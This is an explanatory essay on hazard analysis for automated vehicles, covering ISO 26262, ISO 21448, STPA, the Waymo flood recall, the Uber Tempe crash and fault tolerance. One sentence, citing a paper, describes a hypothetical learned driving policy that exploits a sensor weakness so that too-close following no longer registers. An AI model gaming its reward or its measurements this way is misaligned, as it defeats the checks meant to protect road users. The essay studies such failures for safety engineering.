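In an ordinary car, controllability depends largely on the driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens to controllability without one. It gives the full analysis of a truck that shields roadworks on German motorways, though companies normally keep such analyses confidential. A person drives the truck to the site, and it then follows the work vehicle along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h with nobody on board.

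One of the malfunctions is unintended acceleration on the way to the site. The truck could run into the vehicle in front and kill someone, so the severity is S3, and it makes such a drive for every job, so the exposure is E4. The analysts rated controllability C0 because a heavy truck gains speed slowly and its driver would brake by instinct, and the event came out as QM. If nobody were at the wheel and the driver in front could not get away, the same malfunction would be C3 and ASIL D.

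Stolte and colleagues rated the function that detects obstacles on the hard shoulder and stops for them only QM, because the truck is so slow that a person in its path can generally step aside. At 12 km/h the truck takes 15 seconds to cover 50 metres, so stepping aside is plausible for someone who is looking, but less so for a motorist changing a wheel with his back to the truck. They acknowledge that their severity and controllability ratings rest purely on expert judgement.

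They expect controllability to be generally very low for driverless vehicles with passengers. If so, nearly every event on a robotaxi's list is C3, and the scale no longer separates the urgent hazards from the others. Analysts may then be tempted to rate a machine's ability to avoid harm instead of a driver's. Pandey and colleagues gave the van's own obstacle detection only ASIL B because its automatic braking offers "a degree of controllability". But that braking acts on a signal from the same obstacle detection, so it would do nothing when the detection failed.

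A better way to reduce a rating is to change the design. The roadworks truck must not cross the line between the hard shoulder and the traffic. This goal was first rated ASIL D, the strictest grade, which the sensors, control logic and steering all had to meet. The team then limited the steering angle so that a faulty truck would drift sideways slowly enough for other drivers to react. This lowered the goal's rating to ASIL B, but the limit itself had to meet ASIL D.

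This exchange is attractive for a car with learned components, because engineers can check a fixed limit much more thoroughly than a network that detects lane markings. But the truck only drives along a hard shoulder. A robotaxi has to turn corners, so its steering limit would have to vary with speed and would protect less.

### Danger without a malfunction

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. But a camera that works exactly as designed can still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

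ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, without requiring a malfunction. The behaviour results from a *functional insufficiency*, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For example, a camera's limited contrast is a functional insufficiency, and low sun is a triggering condition.

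Analysts can search for these pairs by starting with a known limit, such as the range of a radar, and asking which roads would expose it. They can also start with a condition, such as hail, and work out what it would do to each sensor and to the planner.

The standard divides all driving scenarios into four kinds, by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Scenarios with water on the road include examples of all four.

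| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A shallow puddle that the car has crossed in tests | A puddle covered in blossom, which nobody has tested and the car crosses safely |
| Hazardous | A flooded underpass that the car is known to misjudge | A flooded underpass that the car would misjudge, if anyone had thought of it |

The underpass is equally dangerous in both cells of the bottom row. Developers have to discover the unknown hazardous scenarios and then make the known ones safe, by improving the car or by excluding the conditions from its operational design domain. They repeat this until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

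ISO 21448 uses severity and controllability to decide which hazards need this work, but it does not assign ASILs. Developers therefore need another way to decide when to stop, and they can work backwards from the harm they are willing to accept. Suppose they accept one serious injury in 100 million hours from driving into standing water. They estimate that the water is too deep in one case out of 20, that somebody is on board in half of those cases, and that one in ten of these ends in a serious injury. Then one entry into water in 400 leads to a serious injury, so a car may drive into standing water at most once in 250,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 3,800 cars that each drive 15 hours a day would have a car drive into water every four or five days. The result is only as accurate as the three estimates, but other people can examine and dispute them.

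### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

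The sensors had found the water and the car had slowed down, so perhaps no part had failed. Waymo's report doesn't establish which of two plausible insufficiencies was responsible. One is a gap in the specification. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but perhaps no rule required the car to stop on a faster road if the water might be deep. The other is a performance limit. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, says in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that driverless cars struggle to measure the depth of a puddle. Engineers could fix the specification with a new rule, but overcoming the performance limit might require a new sensor.

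If the cars can't measure depth, a rule to stop at any water of uncertain depth would be safer for the passengers. But it would also leave cars standing on 40 mph roads in heavy rain, with traffic coming up behind them.

ISO 26262 can be read to cover Waymo's cars driving into floods, because Waymo never intended them to do so and the behaviour therefore departed from the design intent. But the methods that come with a high ASIL, such as duplicate processors and stricter code reviews, mainly ensure that the car carries out its instructions. If the instruction was to slow down and continue, these methods would have made the car more likely to enter the water.

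American recall law does not depend on this distinction, and Waymo reported the behaviour as a defect. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the operational design domain as a first remedy, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The regulator, NHTSA, accepted this as an interim measure in a May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required Waymo to report again on the final remedy.

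The restriction soon proved too narrow. Later in May, after intense rain in Atlanta, one car drove into flood water on a Midtown street. A passenger in another car told WSB-TV that her car got through one pool and then hit a second without slowing as much as she had expected. Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Weather rules can keep cars away from forecast floods, but flash floods can form within minutes on streets that no map marks as flood-prone.

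Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that in November several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams.

### Unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, does not require anything to be broken either. Nancy Leveson, an American safety researcher, developed it because products were becoming more complex and more dependent on software. It treats an accident as a failure of control, and it looks at the commands that people and machines give each other. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out its four steps:

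1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, the commands that would lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Work out the scenarios in which somebody or something would give such a command, or in which a good command would not have its proper effect.

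A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller can fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it last too long or end too soon. The San Antonio car fits the last description because it stopped braking while it was still moving.

This method works well for commands from remote staff. After the construction-zone incidents, Waymo let its remote assistants do more to help cars that enter such zones, so safety now depends more on their instructions. Suppose a car has stopped at a row of cones across a freeway ramp and asks for help. A remote operator looks at the camera image and can send one instruction, "proceed".

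| How "proceed" can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not send it | The crew has gone home and left a few cones behind. The car waits on an open ramp and a lorry runs into it. |
| The operator sends it | The ramp is closed, and the car drives in among the workers. |
| It comes too early or too late | The ramp was empty in the picture, but a worker has stepped onto it before the car moves. |
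| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car also drives through the next row of cones, or stops halfway across a lane when the permission runs out. |

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons why a competent operator would send "proceed" to a car at a closed ramp. The screen might show the question "Is the way ahead clear?", and the operator might truthfully answer yes because the workers are round the bend. The closure sign might be behind the car, outside the camera's view. The list of planned closures might be on another screen, or the operator might have nine more cars waiting. In all these scenarios, the camera, radio link, software and operator perform as the company expects.

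The effect of late instructions is easier to quantify. If the picture is four seconds old when the car starts to move, a worker walking at 1.5 metres per second has moved six metres since it was taken, more than the width of a lane.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. The screen should display the question "Is the road open?" and show planned closures beside the picture. The car should discard any permission based on an old picture, apply each permission to only one row of cones, and remain able to brake for people on its own. A conventional analysis of the car's electronics could easily miss all of these requirements, because none of them addresses a broken part.

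### Which method to use

STPA doesn't rate risk, so engineers can't use it to decide whether the brakes deserve more money than the door locks, or how rigorously a supplier should build a steering motor. They can use ISO 26262's ASIL for both decisions. ISO 26262's analysis is therefore the better choice for electronics whose malfunctions engineers can list. ISO 21448 is better suited to sensors, weather and learned perception, where the danger usually lies in what the system cannot do. STPA is the better choice where several people and machines share control of the car.

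*ISO 21448* also allows the last two to be combined. According to Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2024), the standard suggests using STPA to look for triggering conditions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists STPA beside older techniques that trace the causes or effects of failures, and notes that it may be better at finding dangerous interactions between components. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) applies STPA to vehicles from different makers that drive together. No single company has designed the whole of such a system, so one company's list of malfunctions would not cover it.

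*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) compares STPA with the ISO 26262 analysis for fully automated vehicles. It finds that the two start from different assumptions and complement each other. STPA widens the search beyond component failures, and the ISO analysis adds the driving situations and the ratings. The paper recommends feeding STPA's results into the ISO analysis. It also warns that the two methods' terms do not match, so translating between them requires people who know both methods well.

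Some of the same researchers also applied STPA to the German roadworks truck, which allows a more concrete comparison. *Safety Analysis based on Systems Theory applied to an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, by Bagschik, Stolte and Maurer, starts from accidents, such as a collision with moving traffic, and draws the truck as two nested control loops. The outer loop guides the truck through its surroundings every 100 milliseconds, and the inner loop controls its motion every 20. In the ISO analysis, the corresponding entries are malfunctions such as "unintended steering". The loop diagram makes it natural to ask about timing too, such as what the inner loop does during the five cycles it completes between commands.

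The *STPA Handbook* reports evaluations in which STPA found every causal scenario that traditional analyses found, and many more, at a much lower cost. A longer list is weak evidence by itself, since some of the additional scenarios may be trivial. The handbook has better evidence from a few cases where the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. But the method's proponents chose to report these results, and a skilled team may do well with any method.

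### Hazards that nobody has listed

All these methods depend on people thinking of the right situations. Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds of meetings to agree on the hazards of a truck that drives slowly along a hard shoulder, and they warn that expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios. They describe one test of completeness, in which experts challenge every entry and accept the list once nobody can find a scenario that leads to a new safety goal. This test can still miss scenarios, because the experts can all overlook the same ones.

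A computer can instead list every combination of operating mode, function, malfunction and scene. With 4 modes, 10 functions, 4 guide words and 200 scenes, this produces 32,000 rows. An analyst still has to judge each row, which at two minutes a row would take about six months of full-time work. The list would also omit flooded roads unless someone had included them among the 200 scenes.

Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that there may be too many rare hazards for any such list to cover. How much this matters depends on whether the total risk comes from a few common kinds of surprise or from many rare ones. In the following example, two cities are equally dangerous for an untested car. Developers drive 10 million test miles in each and fix every kind of dangerous surprise they meet, without causing new ones.

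| | City with common surprises | City with rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of dangerous surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once in a million miles | Once in a billion miles |
| Frequency of all kinds together | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in 100,000 miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds found and fixed | 10 | About 100 |
| Frequency after the fixes | Practically zero | Once in 101,000 miles |

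In the second city, the developers have fixed 100 problems but removed only 1% of the risk. After a billion test miles, they would still have missed 37% of the kinds of problem. The rating scales don't help either. A car would meet any one of these problems less than once in a thousand years, so an analyst would rate its exposure E1 at most, and even a fatal and uncontrollable one would get no more than ASIL A. ISO 26262 also has a class, E0, for situations so improbable that analysts may disregard them.

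The argument is weaker if one fix can handle many kinds of surprise. A car that slows down whenever it cannot identify an object doesn't need separate rules for a mattress, a canoe and a wheelie bin. A network trained on more examples may also get better at handling objects that were not among them. How heavy the tail looks therefore depends partly on how finely analysts divide the hazards. But a general response has to be right in every case it covers. In the San Antonio flood, slowing down was not enough, and stopping would have created a different risk on a fast road.

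ISO 21448 calls for developers to keep searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, before and after release, and to use tests to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not require a complete list. A large fleet encounters rare situations quickly. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so a situation that arises once in 50 million trips would turn up about every two years. But any hazard found this way has already put paying passengers and other road users at risk. Much therefore depends on what developers find before release, and UL 4600 helps somewhat by giving them long lists of unusual conditions to consider.

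Developers can also check their test records for signs that they have missed too much. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate how much remains unseen. In the first city, the 100 surprises would include about ten of each kind, so hardly anything remains to be found. In the second, about 99 of the 100 would be of kinds seen only once, so about 99% of the risk still comes from kinds the developers have never seen.

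## Tracing a dangerous manoeuvre to its cause

When a car swerves or fails to brake, engineers trace the failure back to an error, and the error back to a fault, to find out what to repair. In conventional electronics, the search usually ends at a part or a line of code. With a learned component, it can end at several plausible faults, each requiring a different repair.

### A flipped bit in the steering

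Suppose a steering computer stores the required steering-wheel angle in hundredths of a degree. The car is driving straight at 90 km/h, so the stored number is 0. A cosmic ray then hits the memory chip and flips the bit that stands for 1,024, which changes the stored angle to about 10 degrees.

In the 2004 taxonomy, the cosmic ray is an external natural fault and the wrong number is an error. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that makes the harm possible. Here the vulnerability is memory without enough shielding or error correction.

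The effect depends on which number the cosmic ray changed. If it changed the current command, the computer overwrites the error 20 milliseconds later, when the car has moved sideways by less than a millimetre. If it changed a stored correction that the computer adds to every command, the wrong angle persists and the car leaves its lane within about a second.

Engineers can confirm this diagnosis because they know what the number should have been. Reloading the software restores the correct value. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits, can reverse a single flipped bit before the computer uses the number.

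The same methods work for memory that holds a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* treats a random change to a connection in a running network as a conventional fault that only looks specific to machine learning. But a network can also miss a pedestrian when none of its weights have changed since release.

### Five possible faults behind a missed pedestrian

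Suppose a self-driving car hits a man crossing the road at dusk under a large umbrella. The camera image is sharp and the weights match the released file, but the detector's list of objects does not include him. This omission is the error, and investigators could reasonably blame any of the following for it.

| Judged fault | What investigators might find | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only 12 umbrellas among 200,000 labelled pedestrians | Collect and label more images, then retrain |
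| Trained weights | Plenty of umbrellas in the training set, which the network still misses | Retrain with a larger network or different settings |
| Objective | Training penalised a missed person no more than a false alarm | Change the penalties and retrain |
| Specification | Labelling instructions that told staff to skip people whose heads were hidden | Rewrite the instructions, relabel the images and retrain |
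| Decision to deploy | Tests in a dry city, followed by a launch in a rainy one | Keep the cars out of the rain until they pass tests there |

The objective is easy to overlook as a cause because the network may have performed well against it. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 10,000 people and raises 50 false alarms, and a more sensitive setting would miss 40 and raise 200. The current setting is better if every mistake counts equally (150 mistakes against 240), but the sensitive setting is better if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm (a penalty of 600 against 1,050). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* describes a more extreme case, in which a car learns by trial and reward and loses points for driving too close to others. It might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that the short distance no longer registers.

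Measurements can help to distinguish a weak network from a bad decision to deploy it. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines generalisation error as the probability of a wrong answer on new examples drawn from the same conditions as the training data. Developers estimate it with test images kept out of training. Distributional error is the increase in this probability when conditions change. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in its home city and 3% in a new one, the move accounts for two percentage points. Withdrawing from the new city would remove those, but the original 1% would remain. The paper also describes adversarial error, which arises when somebody has altered the input to mislead the network.

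Engineers can test each candidate cause by changing only that one thing and retraining. The result is hard to interpret, because retraining can change a network's behaviour even when the data stay the same. Suppose they retrain ten times on the old images and four of the ten networks detect the man with the umbrella. If they then add umbrella images and train a single network that detects him, they learn very little. If they instead train ten networks with the new images and all ten detect him, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce this result only about once in 10,000 attempts.

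The candidate causes may also form a chain. The labelling instructions could have kept umbrellas out of the training data, which produced weights that respond poorly to them, and the launch in a rainy city then exposed the weakness. The taxonomy can describe such a chain, but it doesn't specify where an investigation should stop. Fixing the earliest cause often makes sense, since the same instructions may have excluded people with large hoods or boxes on their shoulders. However, relabelling and retraining could take months, while the operator can stop running its cars in rain the same day.

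### When a miss becomes a collision

A missing entry in the object list is a failure of the detector but only an error within the car. Like the wrong wheel speed in the earlier example, it does not necessarily cause the car to fail.

Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses a given pedestrian in 1% of them. The car loses track of her for a full second only if the detector misses her ten times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that a given image starts such a run is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%.

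The detector misses 1% of images in both cases. When misses are independent, nearly all the gaps in detection are one image long, whereas when misses are linked, a gap begins only about once in 1,000 images but lasts for ten on average. Developers should therefore report how long the gaps last as well as the miss rate per image, because the length of the gaps matters most for braking.

Even if the detector misses a pedestrian for a full second, the error may do no harm. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, and it travels another 14 metres during a one-second gap in detection. It can still stop easily if the pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, but with the same error at 25 metres, it hits her at about 22 km/h. Software that keeps track of a person for a few images after the detector loses her can bridge short gaps, but it can't help if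 the detector has not yet found her.

### Whether a functional insufficiency is a fault

Nothing was broken in the umbrella case, so engineers disagree about whether it involves a fault. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. Under this definition, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians, as its data sheet states, is in its normal condition and so has no fault. ISO 21448 calls such limits functional insufficiencies.

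Distinguishing faults from limits is useful in practice. A workshop can replace a broken camera, but replacing a working camera that was dazzled by low sun won't help, because the new one will have the same limit. Every sensor also has countless limits, and if each counted as a fault, "removing the faults" would no longer be a meaningful goal.

The opposite position follows from the taxonomy's definition of a fault as the judged cause of an error, which requires neither an abnormal condition nor somebody to blame. Engineers call a cosmic ray a fault although nobody is to blame for it, and they call a programming mistake a fault although every copy of the software contains it. The two vocabularies also correspond closely. A functional insufficiency behaves like a dormant fault, and a triggering condition behaves like what Avižienis and colleagues call an activation pattern, the input that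 makes a dormant fault produce an error.

The broader definition is more useful for tracing causes. It can handle the dazzled camera, because the taxonomy already distinguishes physical faults, which an identical spare can tolerate, from design faults, which require a different design. The narrower definition relies too heavily on the data sheet. A 1% miss rate may be normal for the detector, but nobody would accept a car that hits 1% of pedestrians. But if no available detector does better, calling this one faulty doesn't lead to a repair. The fault is then in the design that relies on the detector alone, or in the decision to drive where it isn't good enough.

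Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, avoid the dispute by starting from the hazard. A *hazard contribution mode* is a way a learned component's output can put the larger system into a hazardous state, whether or not the component has failed. They distinguish four modes, according to whether the output is accurate and whether the component performs as its developers expected from their validation tests.

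| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | A lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but a road crew has removed that marking and its traces are still visible | Known sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Unexpected performance | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by banking left, which earned the most reward in training, although the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

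"Error" here means the distance between an output and a reference value, such as a label, not a wrong internal state as in the 2004 taxonomy. An inaccurate output can therefore be safe. Suppose a car pulls up behind a man who is loading the boot of his car, and its planner aims to stop 0.4 metres from him. Its developers count a distance estimate as accurate if it is within 0.5 metres of the true distance. An estimate that is 0.8 metres too short is inaccurate but only makes the car stop early, whereas one that is 0.45 metres too long is accurate but makes the car touch the man.

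*An Analysis of ISO 26262* concluded that faults in a learned component can cause only one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input, so existing methods of failure analysis still apply. Whether the removed lane marking is a counterexample depends on what the output is judged against. The network correctly measured the distance to a painted line, but its function was to find the lane. In the taxonomy's terms, the component failed because of a specification fault. This category is still useful because developers who look only for inaccurate outputs would miss the problem.

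The repair depends partly on whether the performance was expected or unexpected. Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent the expected modes with better data, objectives and tests. For the unexpected ones, they rely more on detecting and containing the problem while the system is running.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

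| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
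| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room to steer around her; the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors first detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from the typical behaviour of the new class. It treated unknown objects as stationary because they had no typical behaviour, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. For about four seconds, it therefore predicted that she would stand still or move parallel to the car,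 while she was walking across the road.

The software also did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, but it never did so here. Uber knew that people crossed this way and trained its operators for it. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such crossings.

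The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact.

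The delay probably mattered less than it seems. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Uber also limited how quickly deceleration could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that immediate braking within this limit would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The earlier mistakes mattered more, because 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in less than half that distance.

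Volvo's emergency braking might also have prevented the death. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

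The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

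About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and it had no safety department and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road tests.

### Sorting the causes

The following table places each cause in the taxonomy, along with the change that Uber made afterwards.

| Cause | Place in the taxonomy | Uber's later change |
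|---|---|---|
| Wrong and changing classifications | Errors from an unidentified development fault | New software, which classified her correctly in Uber's simulation 4.5 seconds before impact |
| Discarding earlier positions | Development fault | The software keeps them when the classification changes |
| No provision for crossing away from a crosswalk | Specification fault of omission | The software can predict such a crossing |
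| Holding back the brakes | Deliberate development fault without malice | No delay, and hard braking even if it can only soften the impact |
| Switching off Volvo's braking | Deliberate development fault without malice | It stays on, and Uber's radars use another frequency |
| Inattentive operator | Deliberate interaction fault without malice | Two operators, and a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
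| Lack of a safety organisation | Possibly organisational incompetence | A safety department with an experienced head |

"Deliberate" means that somebody intended the action, not the harm. Avižienis and colleagues write that such faults usually result from trade-offs, and that people often recognise them as faults only after a failure. Uber's decisions about the delay and Volvo's braking fit this description well, since it had understandable technical reasons for both.

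The first row is less clear, because the NTSB gives two explanations for the wrong classifications. In one passage, it writes that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, a case the design did not cover. This would be a specification fault. In its analysis, however, it writes that the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there, and it describes identifying objects as difficult for any such system. In that case, the fault could be in the training data, the weights or the objective, and changing the rule about crosswalks would not fix it. Uber's simulation doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new software differed in several ways.

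Only this first row is likely to involve a learned component. The NTSB describes the loss of earlier positions and the missing provision for crossing as design choices, and hand-written software could include the same choices. This supports Nolte and colleagues' objection to blaming everything on machine learning.

The decisions about braking fit the definition of a fault awkwardly. They removed barriers that could have kept an error in the software's model of the road from causing a death, but they did not cause the error. The taxonomy can classify them as faults in the means of fault tolerance, but an investigator who only traced the error back to its origin would not find them.

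Analysts can draw the system's boundary around the car alone, which makes the operator a user who broke a rule, or they can include her, which makes her a means of fault tolerance that failed in a system Uber had designed to depend on her constant attention. The second description is more useful because, according to research that the NTSB cites, people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse when it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* had warned the year before that the standard's definition of a hazard left out harm of this kind, because a driver can become complacent without any malfunction.

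The company's organisation is the hardest part to classify. Avižienis and colleagues recognise organisational incompetence as a source of faults, and they expect a court or a board of inquiry to judge it. But a missing safety department makes many bad decisions more likely, rather than causing a particular error in a particular computer. An analyst could trace the causes further back to Arizona's lack of safety checks on test cars, which the NTSB also lists as a contributing factor.

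The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision contributed. It addressed its recommendations to the national regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities and Uber, which suggests that it expected more from changing organisations than from telling operators to pay attention.

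### Looking for faults in data and training

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* examined how far developers could apply the standard's first edition, from 2011, to learned components. The standard lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. About 40% of those make no sense for a learned component. One example is the rule against reusing a variable name for different purposes, because a network has no variable names in this sense. Developers would have to adapt others, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step. Some work unchanged, including fault injection, in which engineers break connections or change weights at random to see what happens. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong to the lower integrity levels, where the danger is smaller.

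It recommends that the standard state the purpose of each technique and let developers choose how to achieve it. The rule about variable names, for instance, exists to make software clear to its reviewers. This is sensible, but developers of large networks still have to find another way to make those networks clear.

Other recommendations are easier to apply. The standard could require tools that look for faults in a network's structure, learning algorithm or training set. It could also accept partial specifications where complete ones are impossible. For example, developers can specify that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall and reject taller detections. The paper also advised against encouraging end-to-end driving networks, because retraining can rearrange their internal structure and leave engineers with no stable units to examine. Parts of the industry have since adopted end-to-end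 networks, as Tesla did with its 2024 software.

ISO addressed learned components directly in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and it covers dangerous behaviour that results from random hardware errors, systematic errors or insufficient outputs of an AI component. Developers who follow it must therefore address both the flipped bit and the missed umbrella, even if they don't call the missed umbrella a fault. The specification also treats a data set as something that developers specify, design, verify and maintain. If they had required images of people under umbrellas, a check of the data set could have revealed that there were only 12, but the data set could have passed every check if nobody had thought of umbrellas.

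Two of the 2026 research papers mentioned earlier address causes that are especially hard to find. The proposal to let language models draft requirements from regulations and incident reports could help with omissions in the specification. A model given the Tempe report, for example, might propose a requirement about people pushing bicycles across the road. The study of a landing network's internal features concerns causes in the trained weights. If engineers could find the features a detector uses to recognise people, and show that those features respond weakly to someone under an umbrella, they would have a much more specific fault to repair. Mohseni and colleagues warned in their earlier survey that nobody had yet proved such methods complete enough to trace a network's behaviour back to its requirements, and that designers mainly used them to improve networks, not to assess their safety.

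## Keeping the car safe when a part fails

Engineers can't remove every fault before a car goes on the road, so they also design it to cope with faults during a trip. The 2004 taxonomy calls this fault tolerance. It used to be fairly easy in cars, because a faulty electronic system could switch itself off and leave the rest to the driver.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. When it detects a fault in itself, it shuts down and lights a warning lamp, and the driver continues without it.

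A driverless car has nobody to take over if a part fails at speed. Suppose the car is following a motorway curve with a radius of 500 metres at 108 km/h when its computer fails and the front wheels straighten. After one second, the car is 0.9 metres off its path. Even if it brakes immediately at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop. Some part of the system therefore has to keep steering and sensing the road for several seconds after the fault.

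Engineers describe a system's behaviour after a fault as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, but they have used these terms loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) found that some engineers called a system fail-operational only if it carried on as normal, while others required only that it work long enough to reach a defined state. The paper bases its own definitions on whether the system is still in a *safe state*, in which it poses no unreasonable risk, whether it still provides its function, and how well it does so.

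| After the fault, the system is | Safe state | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Continues at full performance | A second steering motor takes over at full strength |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Continues at reduced performance | An engine limps home at low speed |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Stops | A car parks in a lay-by and waits for recovery |
| Fail-unsafe | No | May continue or stop | The steering goes limp in a curve |

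These labels apply to a particular combination of faults. A car with 20 possible faults has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but a label is wrong for the whole car if they have not covered even one combination.

The label also depends on which part of the car an engineer is describing. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors that share the work. When one motor detects a fault, it stops applying torque, so the motor itself is fail-safe. Suppose turning the wheels of a parked car takes 100 newton metres of torque and steering at speed takes at most 40. If each motor can supply 100, the steering is fail-operational. If each can supply only 60, the steering is fail-degraded, because the car can still steer at speed but has trouble parking.

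Safe Halt is an emergency-stop system from a German research project. During normal driving, the main software continually plans an emergency path to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main software fails, Safe Halt follows this path and uses its own obstacle detection to avoid a collision. A selector decides which of the two systems controls the car. The selector has to be fail-operational, because neither system can control the car without it.

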